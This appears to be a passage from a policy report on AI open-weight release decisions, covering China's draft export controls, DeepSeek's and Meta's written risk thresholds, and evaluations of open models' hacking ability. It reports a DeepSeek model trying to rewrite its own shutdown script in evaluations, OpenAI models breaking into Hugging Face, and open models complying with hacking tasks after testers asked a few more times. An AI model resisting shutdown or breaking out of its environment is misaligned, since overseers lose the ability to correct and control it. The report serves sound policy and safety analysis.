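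DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters, but 荣 counts it among the world's ten best models, so its ranking would be enough. The ranking condition looks hard to apply, since leaderboards disagree about which models are best and a model can drop out of the top ten when other companies release better ones.

The draft controls also set separate limits for agents. They restrict planning technology that can divide a job into 20 or more steps and meets set accuracy rates, and technology that coordinates 60 or more agents at once and meets performance conditions. Since developers now train their flagship models to work as agents, a model below the size limit might still fall under these rules.

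The thresholds should rise over time, because a commerce ministry spokesperson promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026).

### How the draft treats open release

A model that crosses one of these thresholds can still be exported from China. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports how the spokesperson said the rules would apply to different ways of offering a restricted model abroad.

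| What the company does | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | Not a technology export |
| Offers a light version that runs on the user's own device | Not a technology export |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's machines | Export that needs a licence |

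The controls don't cover technology that is already public through open release or academic papers, so they place no new limit on the published versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This exemption doesn't apply to ERNIE 5.0 because Baidu has kept it closed, but Baidu can still sell hosted access to it.

On the day of the announcement, Saillofest (2026) asked in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l’exportation de ses modèles d’IA* whether this was the end of China's large open models, but the automatic licence covers their first publication. These models need a licence because the draft covers the largest models and the exemption for public technology doesn't apply to unpublished ones. The spokesperson said that these releases could for the most part go ahead as soon as the company reported them, and gave support for open-source AI as the reason.

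Even an automatic licence is a change, because a developer has to tell the government before it publishes a restricted model, which gives officials a chance to object, formally or in a phone call. The licence presumably covers only restricted technologies. 玉渊谭天 quotes a lawyer who took part in the consultations as saying that companies may not export banned technologies at all, so a model trained on core data would have to stay in China.

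The draft also makes open release more attractive than some of the alternatives. Suppose Moonshot builds a successor to K3 with 3 trillion weights. It could sell access from its own servers without a licence, or publish the weights under a licence that is granted automatically. If it gave the weights privately to an American cloud company for a share of the revenue, it would need an ordinary licence, which officials could refuse. Without that requirement, Moonshot might prefer such private deals once it had contracts with all the large hosts.

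This is much milder than Chen Bing's proposal, which would have required a security assessment before the open release of frontier models. It also seems milder than what officials discussed over the summer, when they were considering limits on overseas access to closed models as well. Lobbying may explain some of the difference. Two lawyers from the consultations told 玉渊谭天 that officials had adjusted some of the AI items since an earlier draft, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns.

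### Registration since October

The ministries started collecting information while the catalogue was still a draft. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any technology on the draft list. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under the control of a foreign owner. The ministry can add other cases by notice. The duty also covers exports that were already under way but not complete.

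The company reports who will receive the technology, in which country, for what use and at what expected price. It must also decide for itself whether its technology is on the list, according to 第一财经's *对拟增列的技术实施出口前登记管理的主要考虑和具体要求是什么？* (2026).

These conditions fit the Manus sale better than they fit model weights posted on Hugging Face. The announcement does not list open release among the cases that require registration, although a public licence arguably licenses the technology for use abroad. DeepSeek and MiniMax seem to have taken the cautious view that open release requires registration. On 22 October 玉渊谭天 wrote that both companies had registered and then completed open release and overseas licensing. It did not say which models.

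ChinaTechNews.com's *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) translates this as the companies "obtained" open-source and licensing rights, which sounds as if officials approved the releases, but the Chinese wording describes a registration followed by a release. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions about it, and state media have an obvious interest in showing that the new rules are harmless.

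Z.ai's release is easier to check. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported on 22 October that people could download GLM-5.3. Z.ai had attended the summer talks about limiting advanced models but still published its flagship.

The public comment period closed on 15 November. The registration duty continues until the revised catalogue takes effect, and the announcement gives no date for that. DeepSeek was evidently still planning open releases on 3 December, when it briefly posted its own conditions for them.

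### What might make Beijing stop open releases

Webster wrote in August, two months before the draft, about what could turn Chinese officials against open weights. A past release is useful for testing one of these ideas only if the danger it describes already existed when officials allowed the release.

Webster doubts the common prediction that the Communist Party will act once dissidents can use open models to organise against it. Anyone who wants to reach many people in China has to get through identity checks and surveillance, and Chinese developers train some political limits into the weights. The strongest models can also need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. That barrier doesn't apply to Alibaba's small Qwen models, which many people can run, and fine-tuning can weaken political limits as it weakens other refusals. But Alibaba has been publishing such models for years, and officials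 would probably have stopped them long before Kimi K3 if they greatly feared this use.

Cyberattacks are a more plausible trigger. Webster cites an American and British government analysis that rated the best Chinese models well behind the best American ones at hacking. The analysis also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from trying to develop attacks. Moonshot published K3 less than three weeks after the first reports that officials were worried about Mythos, so the officials either did not think K3 was dangerous enough to block or were not ready to act.

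Webster also argues that a model is only part of the threat. Anthropic was able to use Mythos to find serious flaws because it had expert staff and a lot of computing power, and China's systems were already vulnerable to attackers with such resources. An engineer at Zhipu similarly told Cheung and Wang that few people could run the biggest models at a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States already had better ones. These arguments are more reassuring about governments than about a criminal group that can rent enough chips for a week.

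The October draft is the best evidence that officials take cyber risk seriously, because it would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of tools for finding software flaws. It is unclear how these rules would apply to a general model that is good at both, and officials would have to decide if a Chinese model became as good at hacking as Mythos. If they counted it as a tool for finding flaws, its developer could apparently publish the weights with an automatic licence, even if the model were as capable as Mythos. If they counted it as technology for generating malicious code, the developer could not export it at all.

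Biological and chemical weapons are harder to judge. The trigger Webster imagines is a laboratory demonstration, and none involving a Chinese model is known, so the releases so far are little evidence either way. The draft restricts some work on disease-causing microbes, but under biomedicine rather than AI. When explaining the AI controls, the spokesperson gave examples of attacks on infrastructure, defence and government systems. Huang Li's proposed list would go further by naming biological and chemical weapons.

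Webster suggests that because Chinese developers lag by about six months, officials can see what goes wrong in America before they decide on the next Chinese release. Such an accident happened in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Moonshot published K3's weights six days after OpenAI explained what had happened, and Alibaba followed with Qwen3.8-Max in August.

This counts against the idea that any alarming American incident is enough, but it is consistent with the more careful version of that idea, because K3 was less capable than the models that broke in. If the six-month gap holds, Chinese developers will have comparable models around January 2027, and officials will then have to decide whether to allow their release.

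The early work on the October draft also fits this explanation. According to 玉渊谭天, officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026, after Manus had agreed to its sale and while concern about Mythos was growing, so it is unclear from the timing which of the two mattered more.

Once the catalogue is in force, Beijing could stop the largest open releases without a new law. It could take open release off the list of cases that get an automatic licence. Developers of restricted models would then have to apply for a licence and wait, and officials could block a release by not answering.

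## DeepSeek and Meta: written capability thresholds for publishing weights

China's draft export controls would let a developer publish a very large model almost as soon as it filed the paperwork. DeepSeek set itself stricter conditions on 3 December 2026, in a 12-page summary of its risk policy. It promised to test each model for dangerous abilities and to keep the weights of its most capable models private unless it found a sufficient safety margin. Meta has had written rules of this kind since February 2025. Both companies use capability thresholds, which are preset levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's rules for releasing a model change.

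Written rules were new for DeepSeek. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety policies as of December 2025, including Meta but not DeepSeek. That month DeepSeek published the weights of its V3.2 model, apparently without testing its safety first, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. The policy summary has disappeared from DeepSeek's website, so the company may still revise it.

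### Separate approvals for hosting and publishing

DeepSeek offers its models through its own app and API, and as weights that anyone can download. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) explains that under the company's AI risk management policy, approval to host a model does not count as approval to publish its weights. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to test every model meant for open release without the filters that run on its servers.

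The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion or deception to change what large numbers of people believe or do. Loss of control includes models copying themselves, improving themselves, or resisting being switched off.

The filters made a large difference in a recent test of a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, to evaluate a version of V4-Pro, and Concordia published the results on 25 November, according to 智东西's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). ChinaTechNews reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of cases with the filters on and 40% with them off. A company that tested only its hosted service would have seen the 12% figure, but people who download the weights get a model that behaves as it did with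 the filters off.

Switching off the filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place, so by itself it is a milder test than the worst-case fine-tuning OpenAI used on gpt-oss.

DeepSeek's evaluators assess what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A model that can deceive people but doesn't tend to is safer than one that deceives them unprompted. The absence of that tendency is less reassuring when the weights are open, because a user can fine-tune the model to do whatever it is capable of.

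### Three tiers in each area of risk

DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model available and with the leading closed models. It does this separately in each of the four areas, because a model that is mediocre overall can still be the most dangerous in one of them.

| Tier | The model's ability in that area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
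| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Complete the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Analyse the red lines, apply strict safeguards, test without filters, consider a staged release and get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Show a safety margin below the red line, record it internally and get the committee's approval |

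ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek refers to red-line categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A red line is a level of risk that the company will not accept. For L2 models, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that still work after the weights are released. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data would qualify, but a filter on DeepSeek's own servers would not.

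For each possible harm, staff record its severity and likelihood, how uncertain they are and why, and what the model adds to the risk. According to 智东西, they record the model's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one. This is a sensible precaution because small increases can add up.

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can postpone the release, use a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

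### An invented example

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that is weaker than the best open model in three areas but equal to the leading closed models at cyberattacks. The scores below are invented to make the comparison easier to follow, and DeepSeek's policy has no such fixed scale.

| Area | New model | Strongest open model | Leading closed models | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 80 | 65 | 80 | L3 |
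| Chemical and biological threats | 50 | 58 | 70 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 60 | 66 | 72 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 45 | 52 | 68 | L1 |

Under DeepSeek's rule, the new model's single L3 result blocks open release until the company has dealt with the cyber risk. A rule based on average scores would let DeepSeek publish the model, because it averages 58.75, slightly less than the strongest open model's 60.25.

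DeepSeek could first decide whether to host the model, because hosting is approved separately and the filters would be running. Before publishing the weights, it would have to test the model without filters in all four areas and compare the cyber results with its red line. Suppose that line were the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. If the unfiltered model never got close, DeepSeek could record the margin by which it fell short and ask the committee to approve the release. If the model succeeded in some attempts, there would be no margin and DeepSeek could not publish the weights.

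DeepSeek could then retrain the model to remove some of its hacking ability. If that lowered the cyber score to 70, the model would be L2 in that area. DeepSeek would no longer need the recorded margin that L3 requires, but it would still have to analyse the red lines, apply the safeguards and get the committee's approval.

### What happens when the reference points move

DeepSeek's tiers are relative thresholds, because they depend on what other models can do. An absolute threshold depends only on what the model could help someone do, such as make a known pathogen. DeepSeek's red lines are closer to absolute thresholds, but a model's tier determines whether staff have to analyse the red lines.

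Suppose DeepSeek waits six months to publish the hypothetical model. In that time, the leading closed models reach a score of 95 on cyberattacks, and a rival publishes an open model that scores 85. DeepSeek's model still scores 80, but it is now L1 in every area. The company could publish it after an ordinary safety assessment, without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

A reasonable argument for this is that publishing DeepSeek's model adds little risk when attackers can already download the rival's stronger one. But the model is still as capable as it was when DeepSeek judged it too dangerous to publish. If 80 was enough to cause serious harm, the rival was wrong to release its model, and the tiers would let DeepSeek treat that mistake as its new standard. The ordinary assessment could still stop the release if DeepSeek found the remaining risk unacceptable, though its staff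 would be looking less closely.

This can happen without any developer making a large jump. If the best open model scores 65 and four developers in turn each beat the record by 5 points, the record rises to 85, yet each developer could truthfully describe its contribution as small. The committee might catch the problem using DeepSeek's record of cumulative risk, if it were willing to block a release mainly because of what other companies had already published.

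The rule is strictest for the leading developer, because any improvement on the strongest open model will normally reach L2, while a follower's slightly weaker model stays in L1. DeepSeek is close to the lead, since its V4.1 Flash tied with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on the Artificial Analysis index in October. Overall scores do not determine the tiers, but DeepSeek's next flagship will probably reach L2 or L3 in at least one area.

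A developer in this position has a reason to wait for another developer to publish first. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max less than two weeks after Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored two points higher. If the models' dangerous abilities tracked their overall scores, DeepSeek's rule would have put Qwen3.8-Max in L1 after K3's release, but perhaps in L2 before it.

When closed models are far ahead, a Chinese open model is unlikely to reach L3. If open models catch up, the range for L2 shrinks, and once the best open model equals the best closed one, any model that matches them is L3.

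Closed developers could also slow down. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January for safety reasons, according to 刘. If American companies delay their releases while DeepSeek keeps improving, DeepSeek will reach L3 sooner. Its models would then face stricter conditions without being any more dangerous.

Relative thresholds are still useful despite these problems. They are much easier to apply than absolute ones, because a company can run the same tests on two models without having to establish how much ability would lead to a real attack. They work best for deciding which models need a closer look, but staying below one is a poor reason to skip that look once the strongest open models are themselves dangerous.

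### Who decides at DeepSeek

The ethics committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. They come from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can also invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews reports that the teams that evaluate safety must be independent of those that manage releases, which should make it harder for a product manager to influence a test result. But product staff can still sit on the committee that decides how to respond to that result.

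ChinaTechNews also points out that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. In the invented example, one committee might think that a model that never completed an attack had a comfortable margin, while another might worry that it had completed nine steps out of ten. The policy would allow either conclusion. 刘 doubts that companies will follow their own safety rules when these conflict with commercial interests, and a rule without numbers is easier to interpret loosely.

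DeepSeek does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for L3 models, so outsiders could learn that a model had passed but not by how much. DeepSeek has some reason to withhold the analysis, because a detailed account of which attacks a model can almost complete would interest attackers. It could instead show the analysis to an independent evaluator, much as it gave Concordia a model to test.

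The policy does require more disclosure than DeepSeek's earlier practice. With each release, DeepSeek must state which risks it assessed, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and explain why it is releasing the model. If it complies, people will at least be able to see whether it did the tests.

### Meta's rules in 2025 and April 2026

Meta's first thresholds sounded much stricter than DeepSeek's. In its first framework, Meta (2025) sorted its most advanced models into three levels of risk, covering cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute (2025) dates version 1.1 to July 2025. In April 2026, Meta replaced the framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which added loss of control to the risks covered.

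| Level of risk | 2025 rule | April 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Release | Deploy |
| High | Do not release; first reduce the risk to moderate | Deploy only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Stop development | Continue development only if the risk stays within acceptable levels |

The change from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations" is smaller than it sounds, because the 2025 version also told staff to reduce a high-risk model's risk to moderate, after which Meta could release it. The change at the critical level is more significant. Meta used to promise to stop developing a critical-risk model until it had adequate safeguards. It can now continue as long as it keeps the danger within limits it sets itself.

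Meta also changed what counts as critical. In 2025 a model had to "uniquely enable" an attack, meaning the attack would not happen without that particular model. This standard was almost impossible to meet, because an attacker could usually get some of the same help from another model or a skilled accomplice. The main standard is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to an attack, meaning it would be a material factor. More models should meet this standard, although Meta has more freedom in what it does with them.

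Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the April version "more rigorous". That is a fair description of the testing and reporting requirements, but less so of the promise to stop. The revision is dated 7 April, one day before Meta launched Muse Spark, which it rated high risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards. Meta could probably have launched the hosted model under the old rules by reducing its risk to moderate, but the new wording avoided an awkward conflict with a heading that read "do not release".

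Meta's commitment to open release also weakened. In 2025, Meta wrote that it intended to continue releasing models openly. In the April version, it removed that sentence from the passage and described shared weights only as one possible source of transparency.

The revision moved Meta away from relative thresholds. In 2025 Meta considered only disasters that nobody could bring about "with existing tools and resources". Open-weight models are existing tools, so each release could have made a threat look less new. In April Meta changed the baseline to a world without general-purpose AI. It still tests comparable models from other companies and publishes the results, but a stronger release from Moonshot or Alibaba should not by itself move a Meta model from high risk to moderate.

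### Meta's numbers

Meta's April rules also contain more numbers than DeepSeek's. In cybersecurity, testing starts with a set of fairly simple hacking puzzles. If a model has a 75% chance of solving the puzzles in any category within ten attempts, Meta provisionally rates it as high risk and moves on to harder tests. This threshold is more cautious than "75%" suggests, because a model that solves a puzzle in only 13% of separate attempts has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75).

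At the second stage, Meta gives examples of what would confirm the high rating. One is completing an attack on a realistic company network without setting off standard alarms. Another is writing working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software.

Some of the safeguards also have numerical targets. For biology, Meta gives the example of BioTIER, which tests whether a model refuses questions that could help someone develop biological weapons. A high-risk model must respond safely at least 80% of the time in ordinary use, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical methods of getting around refusals. The second target is low for such a serious danger, because a model could meet it even if 60% of those attempts succeeded. Meta says it may require more if the model or the way it is released increases the risk.

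These numbers make Meta's decisions easier to check, but the decisions still require judgement. Meta can revise the thresholds, and either Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, or the director of alignment and risk, who works under him, approves each model. Wang also runs the laboratory that builds the models. DeepSeek at least divides the decision among a committee of seven people.

### A harder test for open weights

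Meta's April framework requires the remaining risk to be moderate or lower for both open and hosted models. For a hosted model, Meta has to consider an attacker who uses the API and tries to trick the model into answering, while for open weights it has to consider one who can also retrain the model. Before considering open release, Meta must give a model extra training in dangerous subjects to find out how capable it could become.

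The same model could therefore pass as a hosted service but fail as a download, because a downloaded copy would run without Meta's filters and an attacker could train away the refusals that BioTIER measures. A developer that takes this risk seriously has to rely mainly on the model lacking the dangerous ability.

This makes Meta's approval of Muse Spark Open difficult to assess, because Meta had been unable to rule out high risk for the earlier Muse Spark 1.1 before safeguards were applied. Meta cleared the open model under a newer document, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta's announcement doesn't include that framework's thresholds or an explanation of how they differ from the April thresholds.

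The April framework called for an updated report promptly after a change such as moving a model from closed to open release. Meta published the weights before its full evaluation report, so outsiders had no chance to find a mistake while Meta could still correct it.

Muse Spark Open might have been approved more easily under DeepSeek's relative rule. By October, it was behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in overall ability, so it might have been L1 in several areas. Meta's April baseline does not allow that reasoning. If Meta still gave weight to the stronger models already available to download, it was using a relative threshold again.

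### Have written thresholds stopped a release?

No developer is known to have withheld a model's weights because a written threshold required it. DeepSeek has not yet had time to apply its policy to a new flagship model. It has promised not to publish weights if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but it has also reaffirmed its commitment to open weights, and there is no public example of it choosing between the two.

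The closest case is Meta's first Muse Spark, which Wang said Meta had kept closed because of biological risk. Without the hosted system's filters, the weights might well have failed the April test, but Meta has not said that it rejected an open release under the framework. It also has not cited the framework as a reason for keeping Muse Spark 1.3 closed.

Closed developers have accepted delays for safety. Besides Anthropic's postponement, 刘 reports that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its own safety standards. Internal standards can therefore change what a company does. But neither company was about to publish a flagship model's weights, and a delay is easier to accept than permanently losing control of a model.

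A threshold can also affect a model long before release. A DeepSeek team that expects an L2 review has a reason to remove dangerous biology from the training data, since the policy favours safeguards that still work after the weights are downloaded. If this works, DeepSeek will publish a safer model on schedule, and a count of cancelled releases will not show the threshold's effect.

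## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below lists sixteen retreats by eleven developers. It leaves out DeepSeek's December 2026 policy because DeepSeek has not yet withheld a model under it. It also leaves out Google's removal of Gemma from one website because the weights stayed available.

| Developer and model | Date | Form of retreat | Stated reason | Other pressures | Reversed? |
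|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 | February 2019 | Staged release | Fake news, spam and other misuse | Publicity, need for investment | Yes, November 2019 |
| OpenAI, GPT-3 | June 2020 | Withheld flagship | Revenue, model size, control of misuse | Microsoft's investment | Partly: gpt-oss in August 2025 |
| Zhipu, flagship | 2024 | Withheld flagship | No safety reason known | Revenue | Yes, July 2025 |
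| Mistral, Large | February 2024 | Withheld flagship | No safety reason known | Need for customers, deal with Microsoft | Yes, December 2025 |
| Microsoft, WizardLM-2 | April 2024 | Withdrawal | Skipped safety test | Internal approval rule | No |
| Stability AI, Stable Diffusion 3 | June 2024 | Licence tightening | No safety reason known | Revenue | Mostly, July 2024 |
| EvolutionaryScale, ESM3 | June 2024 | Withheld flagship | Safety, for filtering the open version | Revenue, new investors | Not known |
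| Runway, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | August 2024 | Withdrawal | None | Abuse images in training data | No |
| Meta, Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | Licence tightening, Europe only | Unpredictable regulation | Legal risk | Not known |
| Alibaba, Qwen Max | January 2025 | Withheld flagship | No safety reason known | API and cloud revenue | Yes, August 2026 |
| Microsoft, VibeVoice | September 2025 | Withdrawal | Misuse | Reputation | No |
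| Meta, Muse Spark | April 2026 | Withheld flagship | Biological risk | Future API revenue, heavy spending | Yes, October 2026, for version 1.2 |
| MiniMax, M2.7 | 2026 | Licence tightening | No safety reason known | Other companies reselling its models | No, though revised |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Licence tightening | No safety reason known | Revenue from hosts | No |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | 2026 | Staged release | Safety evaluation | Beijing's talks with developers | Yes, October 2026 |
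| Mistral, Large 4 | October 2026 | Licence tightening | No safety reason known | Competing hosts | No |

Several pressures can be present in one case, but at most one can be the best explanation for it.

| Pressure | Cases where it was present | Cases it explains best |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from selling access | 10 | 9 |
| Expected misuse or dangerous abilities | 5 | 2 |
| Harm or harmful material found after release | 2 | 1 |
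| Law or official pressure | 2 | 1 |
| Internal approval rule | 1 | 1 |

ESM3 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 have no clear main cause. Muse Spark is the most debatable of the nine cases attributed mainly to revenue. If it were counted as a safety case instead, revenue would still be the main cause in eight cases, compared with five for safety reasons of every kind.

Revenue is a better explanation of why these companies withheld weights than of when they did. OpenAI's timing probably depended on having a model that people would pay for, and Mistral's on finding a partner to sell one. No known event explains why Alibaba's closed Max line began in January 2025.

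Developers gave a safety reason in seven of the sixteen cases, and the evidence supports it as the main cause in four. Two of those four were withdrawals of lesser models, and the other two were staged releases that ended with the full weights online. Safety is not the best explanation in any case where a developer kept a flagship closed for longer than the nine months OpenAI took to release GPT-2 in full. That may change, since OpenAI now has a strong safety reason to withhold Astra.

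The developers' returns to open weights have more in common than their earlier decisions to withhold them. OpenAI, Zhipu, Mistral, Alibaba and Meta each withheld a flagship model's weights and later returned at least partly to open releases, most likely because of competition from other companies' open models. DeepSeek's R1 came out before OpenAI and Zhipu reversed course, and Kimi K3 came out before Alibaba and Meta did.

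### Releases that went ahead anyway

Because these cases are all retreats from open release, they can't show how often developers face the same pressures and release weights anyway. Nearly every AI company needs revenue, so finding that need in ten of the sixteen cases is weaker evidence of a cause than it seems. The supposed safety and political triggers have the same problem, and three Chinese releases from 2026 are useful tests of them.

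DeepSeek published V4-Pro in April and Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested both at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 was about as good on short tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. Safeguards barely hindered the testing. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but it complied after the testers asked a few more times. UK AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at hacking when it came out.

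Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own servers on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI released their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested the model on 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws and on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

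| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the software tasks | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The American average on the software tasks comes from The Decoder. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route through it, so this is evidence only that K3 could attack a small, badly protected company. The institutes also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

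Moonshot published the weights on 27 July anyway. The poor safeguards were not a strong reason to delay, because users of open weights can remove refusals. K3's abilities matter more to that decision. It was clearly better at hacking than the best earlier open model, so releasing it added some risk, but it was far behind the closed models. DeepSeek's later policy would have placed such a model in the middle tier for cyberattacks, which does not rule out release.

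By July, Chinese developers were also under political pressure from Beijing and Washington. Webster notes that the Chinese government could have stopped all three releases. These cases suggest that neither considerable hacking ability, weak safeguards nor official concern is enough to stop a release, but we can't infer from them what would happen with a model that matched the leading American models.

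### How far open models are behind

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the last date when the best model overall was not significantly better. On average, the best open model was four months, or 8 points on the index, behind the best model overall.

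This method is lenient towards open models. Epoch repeatedly resamples the test scores and recalculates the index, and an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of those recalculations. If the open model's main score has to be higher than the closed model's, the gap grows to six months.

Epoch's figures might still be too small. Open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because their developers train more heavily for the public ones. Leading companies also have unreleased models that outsiders can't test. UK AISI's figures may be too large, because its staff did not try especially hard to get the best performance out of the open models.

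Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its findings, adds a separate estimate for hacking from October 2026.

| Source | Models or period | Ability | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| UK AISI | Open models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
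| UK AISI | V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The two organisations use different tests, so the last two rows don't show that the gap in hacking widened over the summer. Both organisations agree that the best open models are still several months behind.

A model can be months behind the leading models and still be dangerous. In late October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 per attack, before users received the fixes. UK AISI also found that open models were much cheaper to use, estimating that one long run of its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models it had matched them with.

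### Do developers close when they get ahead?

A common hypothesis is that developers publish weights while they are behind and stop as they approach the frontier. "Behind" can mean behind the best closed model or behind the best open one. The second comparison matters more to a company deciding whether to sell access, because customers won't pay much for a closed model if they can download a better one.

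Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, tested this on 86 language models, using their scores on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. For every 10 points by which a model outscored the best open one, its chance of open release was 10 to 11 percentage points lower.

Once Habibi accounted for that lead, a model's own score made almost no difference. We would expect this if companies were protecting a commercial advantage rather than reacting to how dangerous the model itself was. But the finding is a correlation, many models had no MMLU score, and the data cover models released by early 2025, which were much less dangerous than those of 2026.

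Habibi also built an economic model of the decision. A company can open its model, so that outsiders help improve it and the company's own products benefit, or keep it closed for another period and charge for access. It chooses whichever is worth more:

V = max{V_open(q), V_closed(q, q_B)}

Here q is the quality of the company's model and q_B is the quality of the best free alternative. When a rival publishes a better free model, q_B rises and the income from staying closed falls, but the value of opening doesn't change. This fits very well with Alibaba's return to open weights after Kimi K3.

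The economic model is less accurate in assuming that a company opens an AI model only if it is at least as good as the free alternative, because otherwise nobody would switch to it. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, Mistral's Large 4 and Meta's Muse Spark Open were all worse than the best open model when their developers released them. Buyers evidently care about things other than quality, such as which country a model comes from.

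Epoch's index gives a rough check on newer decisions. The table compares each model with a strong open model already available at the time.

| Model | Date | Score | Open rival | Lead | Weights at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 141 | Qwen3-235B, 146 | −5 | Published |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Qwen3-235B, 146 | +4 | Withheld |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 145 | Qwen3-235B, 146 | −1 | Withheld |
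| Meta's Muse Spark | April 2026 | 155 | GLM-5.1, 150 | +5 | Withheld |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | April 2026 | 150 | GLM-5.1, 150 | 0 | Withheld |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 152 | GLM-5.1, 150 | +2 | Published |

The margin of error is several points, so only the larger differences mean much. OpenAI and Meta behaved as the hypothesis predicts. Meta also published Muse Spark Open only after launching stronger closed models. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies Muse Spark Open as version 1.2.

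Alibaba did not behave as predicted, because it twice kept closed a flagship model that had no clear lead over open ones. In Epoch's tests, Alibaba's own open Qwen3-235B did about as well as Qwen3-Max, although Epoch tested a version of Qwen3-Max without step-by-step reasoning, which probably lowered its score. Mistral also kept Medium 3 closed in 2025, even though it was not a leading developer. A developer that is behind gives up less by releasing its weights, but it may still prefer to sell its models.

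Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are exceptions in the other direction, because they have repeatedly released leading open models. Economic theory doesn't predict this either. Habibi expects small companies to prefer immediate revenue, while larger ones with many products of their own have more to gain from improvements made by outsiders. A developer interviewed for *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) similarly argued that "for small companies, the model itself is all they have".

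Among Chinese companies, the start-ups have been more open with their flagship models than Alibaba, a large cloud company. The start-ups had too little hardware, and foreign customers distrusted their servers, so they would have earned less from keeping their weights closed than the theory assumes. If Moonshot gets enough chips to serve its own customers, it will more closely resemble the small company in Habibi's model.

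None of these start-ups has had a model that matched the best closed ones. The developers that have reached that level, including OpenAI and Meta, keep those models closed, but they could also earn the most from selling access, which may also explain their decision. The stronger form of the hypothesis, that any developer would stop releasing weights once it reached the frontier, therefore fits the record but is largely untested.

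### When customers are hard to keep

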